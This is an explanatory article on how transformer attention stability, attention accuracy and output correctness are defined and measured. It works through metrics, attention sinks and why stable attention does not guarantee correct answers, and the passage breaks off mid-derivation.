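# Attention stability and output correctness in transformers

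## What are attention stability, attention accuracy and output correctness?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. When a transformer processes one place in a text, its central operation, attention, draws on other places and gives each a numerical weight. Attention stability is how little those weights change when the input changes slightly. Attention accuracy is how much of the weight falls on the words that the correct answer depends on. Output correctness is whether the model's answer matches a reference answer. A model can have any one of these properties without the other two, so stable attention does not guarantee that the model used the right part of its input or answered correctly.

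### How attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original model). An attention head then multiplies the vector at each position by each of three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind of information the position contains, and the value is the information itself.

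To work out what one position receives, the head takes the dot product of that position's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of each available token, and divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. This gives each token a score $s_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output $o$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

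$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The weights $a_i$ make up the head's attention pattern from that position. Suppose only three tokens are available, "lives", "Paris" and "Bangkok", with scores 0, 1 and 3. The exponentials are 1, 2.7 and 20.1, so the weights are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, and the output is mostly the value vector of "Bangkok". Because of the exponential, a two-point difference in score makes one weight about seven times the other. Models that write from left to right mask later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

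One head's output is a small part of the whole computation. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, joined their outputs and multiplied the result by another matrix. It added this to the vector already at the position, then applied a small feed-forward network to each position separately, and it stacked six such layers. The first layer mixes in information from other tokens, so from the second layer on, the vector at the position of "Bangkok" is no longer only about Bangkok. Any single attention pattern may also matter very little to the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which most of the 144 heads in BERT, a transformer from 2018, contributed minimally to performance.

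### What each measurement needs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how models keep facts about different people apart in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* Their main test passages name two people and two countries, and the question is which city one of the people lives in. A simpler version, with the cities written out, goes like this:

> Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok. Which city does Bob live in?

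The evidence token, which carries the information the answer depends on, is "Bangkok". The "Bob" in the same sentence arguably counts too, since "Bangkok" answers the question only because it is Bob's city. Any figure for attention accuracy depends on which tokens are counted as evidence.

To measure attention stability, a researcher runs the model on the passage, records a head's pattern from the position where the answer begins, then makes a small edit, runs the model again and compares the patterns. Replacing "lives" with "resides" is a meaning-preserving edit, because Bob's city is still Bangkok. If the weight on "Bangkok" was originally 0.84 and is 0.83 after the edit, and the other weights are similarly close, the pattern is stable under that edit. Several formulas can express the difference as a single number. The measurement requires only a second run and access to the model's internals,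 so the researcher doesn't need to know where Bob lives.

Attention accuracy can be measured from a single run, but someone has to mark the evidence tokens. In *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016) proposed a simple version for image captioning, which adds up the attention weights inside a region marked by a human annotator. In their illustration, the cells inside the box have weights of 0.12, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, for a score of 0.54. For the passage about Bob, the score is just the weight on "Bangkok". The raw sum can mislead because a large region receives a lot of weight even when attention is spread evenly. When Liu, Mao and colleagues made a captioning model reproduce the reference captions for a standard photo collection, its average score was 0.38, compared with 0.32 for weight spread evenly over the image.

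Measuring output correctness requires only the answer and an answer key, not access to attention. A common automatic test, exact match, can reject correct answers because it requires the same string after minor clean-up. It would mark "the Thai capital" as a wrong answer about Bob. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) reports 2,758 exact-match failures among 6,000 answers from a question-answering system. In 1,510 of them, the system had read every paragraph that the benchmark labels as necessary. Some of these are presumably reasoning errors and some may be right answers in different words, but the count doesn't separate them. Feng and Steinhardt avoided the wording problem by comparing the model's probabilities for the candidate answers, correcting for candidates that get higher probability regardless of the question.

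### How the three come apart

The table below gives invented weights for a single head, before and after the edit from "lives" to "resides".

| Case | Weight on "Bangkok" | Weight on "Paris" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, accurate and correct | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.11 → 0.12 | Bangkok |
| Stable but wrong attention | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.84 → 0.83 | Paris |
| Right attention, wrong answer | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.11 → 0.12 | Paris |
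| Wrong attention, right answer | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.84 → 0.83 | Bangkok |
| Unstable attention, right answer | 0.84 → 0.45 | 0.11 → 0.50 | Bangkok, both times |

Stable but wrong attention gets the same stability score as the case where everything works. The weights move by the same amounts in both cases, but between different cities.

Feng and Steinhardt found that models attach a kind of internal label to each name and its matching country, and answer by retrieving the country whose label matches the name's. When they switched the two countries' labels inside LLaMA-30b without changing the text, accuracy fell from 0.99 and 1.00 for the two people to 0.00 and 0.03. Switching the names' labels as well brought accuracy back to 0.97 and 0.99. So if a model mislabelled Bob's city, a head would probably settle on the wrong city quite consistently, and using a synonym elsewhere in the sentence would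 not fix that.

With only two people, this model almost never makes the mistake unaided. Longer lists are harder. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of up to twenty such entries. They found that one signal used for the lookup is the entry's position in the list. This signal works well at the beginning and end of the list but is imprecise in the middle, where it also favours neighbouring entries. They found this by transplanting internal vectors between prompts rather than by reading attention patterns, so the result suggests a plausible way for attention to go wrong but doesn't show it happening.

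A model can attend to the right token and still answer wrongly because the weight on "Bangkok" only determines how much that token's value vector contributes to the attention output. It doesn't determine what the vector contains or what later layers do with it. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this in models that answer questions about images. They used images in which people had marked the relevant region, and found that the deeper layers put more attention on that region than on the rest of the image even when the model answered wrongly.

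The opposite mismatch can happen because another head carries the information, or because the model already has the answer from training. Training is often enough for questions about real people, but not much help with an invented Bob. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common mismatches are on one benchmark of questions about books. Answer and evidence were both right in 18.8% of cases and both wrong in 47.3%. In 14.2% the answer was right and the evidence wrong, and in 19.7% the evidence was right and the answer wrong. But "evidence" here means the support a model gives in words, as judged by another model, and measuring attention instead might well give different proportions.

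Attention stability also differs from answer stability, which is how often the final answer stays the same when the input is altered. *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that calls a film "just plain horrible". Replacing "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" moved an ordinary attention model from 99.9% confidence that the review was negative to 59.2% confidence that it was positive. Under another training method, the attention pattern changed even less, by 0.004 on a measure where 0 means identical patterns, but the prediction still flipped to positive. This is a single example chosen as an illustration, so it shows that an answer can flip when attention barely changes, but not how often that happens.

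The points above apply to edits that don't change the correct answer. If an edit instead swaps the names in the passage, so that Bob lives in Paris and Alice in Bangkok, the evidence moves to the opening sentence. When an edit changes the meaning like this, an attention pattern that stays the same is faulty.

### Stability and sharpness

Sharpness is how concentrated a pattern is on a few tokens in a single run. It is easy to confuse with stability, partly because some researchers use the word "stable" for something they read off sharpness. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, call a pattern stable if further training would hardly change it, and they estimate this from how spread out the weights are. The connection runs through the derivative of the softmax. Let $J$ be the matrix of how much each weight changes per tiny change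 in each score. Its diagonal entries are $a_i - a_i^2$, so their sum, the trace, is

$$\operatorname{tr}(J) = 1 - \sum_i a_i^2$$

For the three-token example with weights 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, this is about 0.27, and for three equal weights it is 0.67. A sharp pattern does resist small changes in its own scores. How far training would move it also depends on the size of the gradient that reaches the head, which Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge they do not measure.

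A sharp attention pattern can jump to another token when an edit to the input changes the scores by more than a tiny amount. For example, if "Bangkok" has a score of 100 and "Paris" a score of 95, "Bangkok" gets a weight of 0.993. If the key vector of "Paris" then becomes 10% longer, its score rises to 104.5 and its weight to 0.989. The pattern is about as sharp as before, but it is now focused on the wrong city. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) predicted such jumps in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* and named them "circuit collapse". In models trained to add numbers, they saw it at a rate of about 1% when they perturbed the lengths of the vectors by up to 10%. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) also separates sharpness from stability, through theoretical analysis. In one case it analyses, each token's attention concentrates on a single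 other token, and stability then depends on the probability that noise leaves the same token selected.

A head can also be stable when its attention is as diffuse as possible. If it spreads its weight evenly over every token both before and after a synonym swap, its pattern has not changed.

### Why people want stability to stand in for correctness

Live users' questions come without marked evidence tokens and generally without an answer key. In an example from Ostmeier and colleagues, a parent asks whether a child weighing 24 kg can have aspirin for a fever. The model calculates a dose from the weight but does not account for the fact that children with a fever should avoid aspirin altogether. Having an expert check every such answer is impractical at scale, and a second model acting as judge can also make errors. A score computed from the attention weights requires neither an expert nor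 a judge model. Comparing two runs requires an extra run, while a sharpness score like theirs adds less than 1% overhead to producing the answer, because the model has already computed the weights.

The idea that stable attention goes with correct output also rests on an intuition that a model that has found the right information will keep attending to it. Attention patterns encourage this intuition because, as Kadem and Zheng point out, they are explicit token-to-token maps that look a bit like human reading. Kadem and Zheng also describe experiments in which very different patterns produced identical predictions, which is a reason not to read too much into any one pattern.

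Testing whether a score can replace an answer key requires questions that have a key. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three correct answers have stability scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

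Ostmeier and colleagues compute the AUROC over answers, to test whether their score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Liu and colleagues compute it over image patches, to test whether a layer's attention ranks the marked evidence above everything else. This second AUROC measures attention accuracy, and a layer can score well on it even when the model answers the question incorrectly.

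## How is attention stability measured?

To measure attention stability, researchers choose edits to a text, match the tokens of the original and edited versions, and pick a measure of difference. Comparing the attention patterns before and after an edit then gives one number for every head and position. Researchers combine these numbers and compare the total with the change that unrelated text would cause. Choices at each step can change the result considerably.

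### Choosing the edits

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied six kinds of edit to 300 passages of ordinary prose. The edits replaced characters at random, simulated typos by swapping in characters from neighbouring keys, replaced tokens or whole words with random ones, substituted synonyms from a dictionary database, and shuffled the tokens inside a window. Typos and synonyms usually preserve the meaning, but random replacement often doesn't. If "Bangkok" becomes "cabbage", the evidence is gone, and it isn't an error for a head to attend elsewhere.

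The same edit rate can cause very different amounts of damage. Chan and colleagues scored how much a model's generated text changed on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, randomly replacing characters at a 5% rate gave a score of 0.544, while replacing words with synonyms at the same rate gave 0.130. This is partly because changing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words.

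Random edits also understate the worst case. Chan and colleagues compared random token replacements with replacements chosen to hurt the model as much as possible, at the same positions. The model's average negative log-likelihood, which is higher when it predicts the text less well, was 3.9 on clean passages. At a 30% replacement rate, random replacements raised it to 8.5 and the chosen ones to 11.0. These figures describe the model's predictions rather than its attention, but an attention head could similarly stay stable under many random edits and still change under one chosen to disrupt it.

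Some edits test why an attention pattern is stable. A head that attends from "atmosphere" to "tense" in "tense atmosphere" might be attending to the word that determines the meaning, or simply to the previous token. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) distinguishes these explanations by inserting filler, as in "tense kind of atmosphere", and measuring how much attention still goes to "tense".

### Matching the tokens

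Suppose the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps "lives" whole but splits "resides" into "res" and "ides". Changing "Bob lives in Bangkok" to "Bob resides in Bangkok" then moves every later token one place to the right, so "in" takes the old position of "Bangkok". A position-by-position comparison would show a large change even if the head put 0.84 of its weight on "Bangkok" both times.

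Chan and colleagues cut their passages to 128 tokens, which makes the attention matrices the same size, but they point out that the entries still don't correspond. For the experiments that needed matching positions, they used only random token replacement and shuffling, which keep the token count fixed.

A better solution is to add up the weights on the pieces of a word, so that "res" and "ides" together count as one item to set against "lives". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, do this for longer stretches of text. Suppose that an output segment $G$ covers $n$ positions, and that position $i$ gives token $j$ the weight $a_{ij}$. The attention from $G$ to a source segment $S$ is then

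$$C(G,S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in G} \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}$$

The formula sums over the tokens that receive attention and averages over the positions that give it, so the values for one output segment sum to one when the source segments cover all the available tokens. Li and colleagues compare these values between the clean and edited inputs. If each sentence is one segment, a head's attention can shift from "Bangkok" to "Bob" within the same sentence without changing the values. Merging tokens can lower the measured difference between two patterns but never raise it, so coarse segments make attention look more stable.

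Another way around the problem is to compare only how spread out the two patterns are. Spread is usually measured by the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when all the weight is on one token and largest when the weight is even. This requires no token matching, but the entropy should be divided by its maximum for the number of tokens available, as Chan and colleagues do. Entropy measures only sharpness, so it stays the same if a head swaps the weights on "Bangkok" and "Paris".

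Even a difference in entropy may come from the tokenizer. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) looks for heads that respond specifically to typos by measuring how far their attention is from uniform. It compares text containing typos with clean text and with a "split" version, apparently to rule out heads that react only to words being split into more tokens.

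### Comparing two patterns

Let $p$ be the pattern before the edit and $q$ the pattern after it, with the tokens matched. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The total variation distance between two attention patterns is the share of the weight that moved, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no token in common. If $p = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10)$ and $q = (0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10)$, the absolute differences are 0.10, 0.10, 0 and 0, and the distance is half their sum, 0.10.

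Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each pattern with their average, $m = \frac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

In the example, $m$ is $(0.65, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10)$. The first sum is $0.70\ln(0.70/0.65) + 0.10\ln(0.10/0.15)$, or about 0.0113, and the second is about 0.0095. Adding half of each gives about 0.010 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Each sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is itself a common measure of difference. But it can be infinite when applied directly to $p$ and $q$, if one pattern gives a token zero weight and the other doesn't. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) prefers Jensen–Shannon divergence for this reason, and because it gives the same result when $p$ and $q$ are swapped. The maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence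 is $\ln 2$, about 0.693 nats.

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ most heavily weighted tokens that the two patterns have in common. In the example, the first token has the highest weight in both patterns, so the top-1 overlap is 1. The top-2 overlap is ambiguous because three tokens tie for second place in $p$. Some researchers divide the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens in the two top-$k$ sets combined, instead of by $k$, which gives lower figures for partial overlap.

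| Before | After | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (nats) | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.41, 0.39, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.39, 0.41, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.253 | 0 |

In the second row, very little weight moves, but top-1 overlap drops to 0 because the top two tokens started with nearly equal weights. Jensen–Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so it makes small changes look even smaller. The change in the first row is 10% of the maximum total variation distance but only 1.5% of the maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence. A value such as 0.01 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

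### The first token

Whatever the text is about, a head in a trained model often puts most of its weight on one token, usually the first, called an attention sink. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) shows that comparisons of attention patterns can depend on whether researchers keep the sink or remove it and rescale the other weights to sum to one. Researchers rarely report which they did. In ten models, this choice reversed 17% to 47% of judgments about which of two heads was more similar to a third.

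The arithmetic is the same whether we compare different heads or one head before and after an edit. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token, 0.08 to "Bangkok" and 0.02 to "Paris", and an edit swaps the two cities' weights. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.019, so the head looks very stable. If we remove the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, the pattern goes from (0.80, 0.20) to (0.20, 0.80), and the divergence is 0.193. Now suppose a different edit lowers the first token's weight to 0.70 but keeps the four-to-one ratio between "Bangkok" and "Paris". With the first token included, the divergence is 0.032, which is a worse score than the one for swapping the cities.

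When the attention sink receives at least 0.8 of the weight in both patterns, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them stays below 0.14 nats, no matter how the remaining weight is distributed. Sink weights this high are ordinary: Papamichalis and Ruane report an average of 0.84 for Llama-3.2-1B.

They recommend separating the change in the sink's weight from the change in how the head divides the remaining weight. Their own distance uses logarithms of the ratios between weights, and its square is exactly the sum of those two parts. Its drawback is that a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5, and most tokens in a long text have tiny weights. Leaving out the sink can also mislead, because if only 2% of the weight is left, even a large change in how the head divides that 2% may hardly affect the head's output.

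### Combining heads and choosing a baseline

The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so a 128-token passage produces 18,432 attention patterns, and the researcher has to decide which matter. For question answering, the position where the answer begins is a natural choice. To include later positions in the answer, the researcher can feed the model the same answer text in both runs. Otherwise the two answers may differ, and then their positions won't match.

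Averaging over heads is common, but it can hide a large change in one head. Suppose one head in a layer of 16 moves by a total variation distance of 0.80 and the other 15 move by 0.01 each. The average is 0.06, which looks stable even if the head that moved most was the one finding Bob's city. Averaging the weights before comparing them hides even more, because opposite movements cancel. If one head moves from "Paris" to "Bangkok" and another does the reverse, the averaged pattern doesn't change. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) averages weights in this way over the 16 heads of the last layer.

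In the blog post *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, emilyzfliu found that random token replacement made some GPT-2 heads spread their attention and others concentrate it. The post then describes switching off the heads whose entropy had changed most, one at a time. Under token replacement, this made almost no difference to the output. Under character replacement, switching off either of two heads in the last layer brought the output noticeably closer to the model's output for clean text. These results suggest that a large change in a head's attention may or may not matter to the output.

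Chan and colleagues found more evidence of this by activation patching, in which they ran the model on edited text but replaced one head's output with its output on clean text. They also scored each head on how strongly it promotes, as the next word, whatever token it attends to. Under random token replacement, this copying score correlated at 0.74 with how much patching the head repaired the model's predictions, but the change in the head's entropy correlated with the copying score at only 0.13. These results suggest that researchers should report heads separately, or at least give the largest change alongside the average, and use interventions to find out which heads affect the answer, although the correlations don't prove that copying made those heads matter.

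Measuring attention stability requires a baseline from unrelated inputs, because some heads produce nearly the same attention pattern on any text. A head that always attends to the previous token scores perfectly on every synonym swap, but it would score just as well if the whole passage were replaced with an unrelated one. Researchers can detect such heads by computing the same distance between attention patterns from unrelated passages of equal length, matched by position. If an edit produces a divergence of 0.010 and unrelated passages produce 0.012, the head barely depends on content. A divergence of 0.010 under an edit is much more informative if unrelated passages produce 0.30, because the head's attention does vary with content.

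The unrelated passages should not share a template. If the baseline only replaced Bob and Bangkok with Carol and Oslo, a head that correctly found the city would attend to the same position in both passages, and would appear just as insensitive to content as a head that ignores it.

### An estimate from a single run

The trace that links sharpness to stability needs only one run, and it follows from the softmax formula. Writing $p_i = e^{s_i}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and applying the quotient rule gives

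$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{e^{s_i}Z - e^{s_i}e^{s_i}}{Z^2} = p_i - p_i^2, \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{e^{s_i}e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = -p_i p_j \quad (i \neq j)$$

In matrix form this is the softmax Jacobian:

$$J = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

Here $\operatorname{diag}(p)$ has the weights along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $pp^\top$ has $p_i p_j$ in row $i$, column $j$. Because the weights sum to one, the diagonal entries of $J$ add up to the trace given earlier, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$.

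For the sharp pattern $(0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$, the squares sum to 0.9412, so the trace is $1 - 0.9412$, or about 0.06. For a uniform pattern over four tokens, it is $1 - 4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. If the second token's score rises by 0.1, its weight increases by about 0.001 in the sharp pattern and about 0.019 in the uniform one. HeadEntropy, the score that Ostmeier and colleagues use to predict whether an answer is correct, is an average of this trace.

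The trace also depends on the number of tokens. A uniform pattern over $n$ tokens has a trace of $1 - 1/n$, which rises from 0.75 for four tokens to 0.99 for a hundred. A long prompt may therefore have a higher trace than a short one for reasons unrelated to how well the model processes it.

The trace doesn't measure how far the scores move when someone edits the text. In the sharp example, the leading token's score is $\ln 97$, or about 4.6, above the others. If an edit raises the second token's score by 5, the Jacobian predicts that its weight will rise from 0.01 to about 0.06. The softmax gives it 0.60, which is now the largest weight. The Jacobian's estimate is accurate only for small changes in the scores, and a researcher can't tell from a single run whether the changes will be small, because that depends on the edit and on what earlier layers do with it.

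### How large was the disturbance?

An attention pattern that moves by 0.10 after a drastic edit is more robust than one that moves by 0.10 after a trivial edit. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) developed measures that account for the size of the edit. They studied methods that explain a model's prediction by giving each input feature an importance score, but the measures can be applied to attention by using an attention pattern in place of those scores.

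An earlier measure, by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest ratio found among nearby inputs. Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes instead. If $e_x$ is the explanation for input $x$, and $x'$ is a nearby input for which the model predicts the same class, their relative input stability is

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \right\rVert}{\max\left(\left\lVert (x - x')/x \right\rVert,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

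The double bars denote the size of a vector, the divisions inside them are entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability. A second version replaces the change in the input with the percentage change in the model's internal vectors, and a third uses the change in the model's raw output scores.

They added the other versions because a model can process two similar inputs differently. In a small neural network that they trained to classify points, some slightly shifted points kept their predicted class while their internal vectors moved close to those of the other class. An accurate explanation should change in such cases, but a measure based only on the input would rate it as unstable.

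Distance between text inputs is hard to define, so it is often more useful to divide the change in a head's attention pattern by the change in the vectors entering its layer. Suppose a synonym swap changes those vectors by 5% and a paraphrase changes them by 50%, and the head's pattern moves by a total variation distance of 0.10 each time. The ratios are 2 and 0.2, so relative to the change in its input, the head is ten times as sensitive to the synonym swap as to the paraphrase. Total variation distance works better here than percentage changes in each weight, because a weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.001 has risen by 900% but is still negligible.

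The ratio still treats all disturbances of the same size alike. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) changed internal vectors by equal amounts, either by rotating them or by changing their length. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, rotating the vectors raised attention entropy by 0.129, while changing their length raised it by 0.025. The pattern did not appear in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the effect of direction may vary between models.

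A low ratio isn't always desirable either. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that limiting this kind of ratio makes explanations insensitive to all small edits, including those that change the prediction. For example, inserting "not" is a small edit that can change the prediction.

### Stability across training runs

Some researchers use "attention-head stability" to mean that similar heads appear each time someone trains the same kind of model from scratch. This is different from stability under edits to the input. For example, every training run might produce a head whose attention shifts to the wrong city name whenever a synonym replaces a word in the prompt. That head would be highly stable across runs even though it is unstable under edits.

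In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured attention stability in 26 variants of a GPT-style model. They trained copies of each variant from different random starting weights, with 50 copies of each variant that had two, four or eight layers and five of each that had twelve. Heads have no fixed order, so the third head in one copy may correspond to the seventh in another. They therefore compared the attention weights of each head in one copy with those of every head in the same layer of another copy, using a fixed set of prompts. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional, and kept the highest value. The head's stability was the average of these highest values over all the other copies.

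In an eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Deeper models trained with AdamW, a training algorithm that keeps shrinking the model's weights, were more stable, although they predicted text about as well as the others. So models with similar performance can have noticeably different attention heads.

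Every layer adds its output to a running vector at each position, and this vector was more consistent between copies than the heads were. This may help explain how copies with different heads make similar predictions. Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and found that unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers than in earlier ones, though the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

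The best-match method probably makes some layers look more stable than they are. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers closely resemble others in the same layer, so nearly any of them will have a good match in another copy. Middle-layer heads are more distinctive and harder to match. Cosine similarity can also overstate stability, because two heads that share a large attention sink score close to 1 almost regardless of what else they attend to. The largest model in the study had 124 million parameters, and the middle layers of much larger models could behave differently.

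## Does stability logically guarantee attention to the right tokens?

No. A head can produce the same attention pattern after every edit and miss the right token every time. The argument that stable attention must be right has two premises:

1. The head's attention pattern barely changes under meaning-preserving edits.
2. Any head whose pattern barely changes under such edits is attending to the tokens that the correct answer depends on.

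If a head's attention is stable, and stable attention is always on the right tokens, then the head is attending to the right tokens. A researcher can check the first premise by running the model twice. The second premise is false, but it is easy to confuse with its more plausible converse, that a head that has found the right tokens will keep attending to them.

Even the more plausible claim has exceptions. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to prove that a head's top token, the one with the most weight, stays the same under every change to the model's input vectors up to a chosen size. They tried it on two GPT-2 heads that earlier research had identified as attending from a repeated name to its earlier mention. One head behaved as expected in 36 of 60 sentences, but they could prove its top token stable in only one of the 60. The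 other behaved as expected and was provably stable in all 60. Two heads that don't have this role were also provably stable in all 60. A failed proof doesn't show that the top token would change. In GPT-2's first layer, though, proofs failed in 29.8% of cases and a search found counterexamples in 27.3%, so most of the failures there probably reflect real instability.

### Comparing a model with itself

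A stability score compares two attention patterns from the same model, while attention accuracy compares a pattern with the tokens someone has marked as correct. Suppose Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives elsewhere. Two nearly identical patterns focused on "Paris" are right if the question is where Alice lives and wrong if it is where Bob lives, but their stability score is the same either way.

The word "evidence" can obscure the difference between stable attention and attention to the right tokens. Zhang and colleagues prove, among other properties, that the weight on a head's "evidence tokens" stays above a threshold. In their experiments, the evidence is either a fixed pair of positions or the token that the head attended to most on the original input. Under the second definition, a head that attends most to "Paris" on the original input passes if it keeps enough weight there, whether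 or not "Paris" is the right token.

### A head that ignores the question

A head could give the first token a score of 10 and every other token a score of 0, whatever the text. With 20 tokens, the first gets a weight of 0.999. Swapping in a synonym, paraphrasing with the same number of tokens or replacing the whole passage doesn't change the pattern. In the passage about Alice and Bob, the head always attends to "Alice", which is right for the question of who lives in Paris but not for where Bob lives.

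In a model that writes from left to right, the first token's attention is perfectly stable. The token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1.

Repetition can also determine where a head attends. Chan and colleagues tested for heads that attend to repeated tokens by feeding the model a random sequence twice in a row and measuring how much attention each token in the second copy gave to its counterpart in the first. A head can score perfectly on this test even though the random tokens contain no question to answer.

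Attention can be stable without training. In one case, *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* models an untrained layer with random weights, where each token attends to a single other token. The layer picks that token essentially at random, so even if its attention is stable, it is right only by luck.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1,218 parameters to find a repeated token, and its more stable attention head turned out to be the less useful one. They could prove that this head's top token was stable in 97% of cases, compared with 72% for another head. They concluded that the more stable head was largely inert, while the other shifted its attention to follow the repeated token. When they removed the stable head, accuracy stayed at 100% under deliberately harmful perturbations of three sizes, but when they removed the responsive head, it fell to 90% at the two larger sizes. Removing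 either head made no difference on unaltered inputs, so the evidence that the responsive head was more useful comes only from the perturbed inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as a minimal proof of concept.

### Shuffling the weights

Another problem with a score based on sharpness is that it doesn't depend on which token has which weight. The trace of the softmax Jacobian is one minus the sum of the squared weights, so rearranging the weights among the tokens doesn't change it. If the weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the trace is about 0.27 whether "Bangkok" has the largest weight, the middle one or the smallest.

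Three weights can be assigned to three tokens in six ways. Averaged over all six, the weight on "Bangkok" is one third, the same as if the head spread its attention evenly. With $n$ tokens the average is $1/n$, however sharp the pattern is. So if we know only the trace, we have no logical reason to prefer one token over another.

A more exact measure of sensitivity doesn't help. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, worked out how much weight can move in total when every score shifts by a tiny amount. The answer depends on

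$$\theta(p) = 4 \max_S \, p(S)\,(1 - p(S))$$

where $S$ is any group of tokens and $p(S)$ is their combined weight. The value is 1 if some group has exactly half of the weight, and 0 if one token has all of it. For a weight of 0.84 on one token, it is $4 \times 0.84 \times 0.16$, or about 0.54. This is a better guide to stability than sharpness is. For example, the weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 are sharper than an even spread over four tokens but just as sensitive, because both can be split into equal halves. But $\theta$ also stays the same when the weights are shuffled, and a head with all its weight on the wrong token gets the same perfect score of 0 as a head with all its weight on the right one.

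Ostmeier and colleagues state that their score uses the spread of attention, not its location. They hypothesize that it is connected to correctness because correct answers rely on associations that training has reinforced, and the attention behind those associations has settled. To check this, they tested a one-billion-parameter model on 1,000 trivia questions at five stages of training. Between stages, the trace fell by 0.0035 more on the tenth of questions where the correct answer gained the most probability than on the middle 80%. This effect is statistically clear but very small. The trace didn't fall in the same way on the tenth where the correct answer lost the most probability, but that group could include both forgotten facts and newly learned errors. Attention might also settle on a misconception if the training text repeats it often enough.

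### How far ahead the top token is

A head's top token is safe if its score is far enough ahead. Suppose token $t$ has the highest score, and it leads every other token $j$ by more than $2\varepsilon$. If an edit moves every score by at most $\varepsilon$, the new scores $s'$ satisfy

$$s'_t \ \ge\ s_t - \varepsilon \ >\ s_j + \varepsilon \ \ge\ s'_j$$

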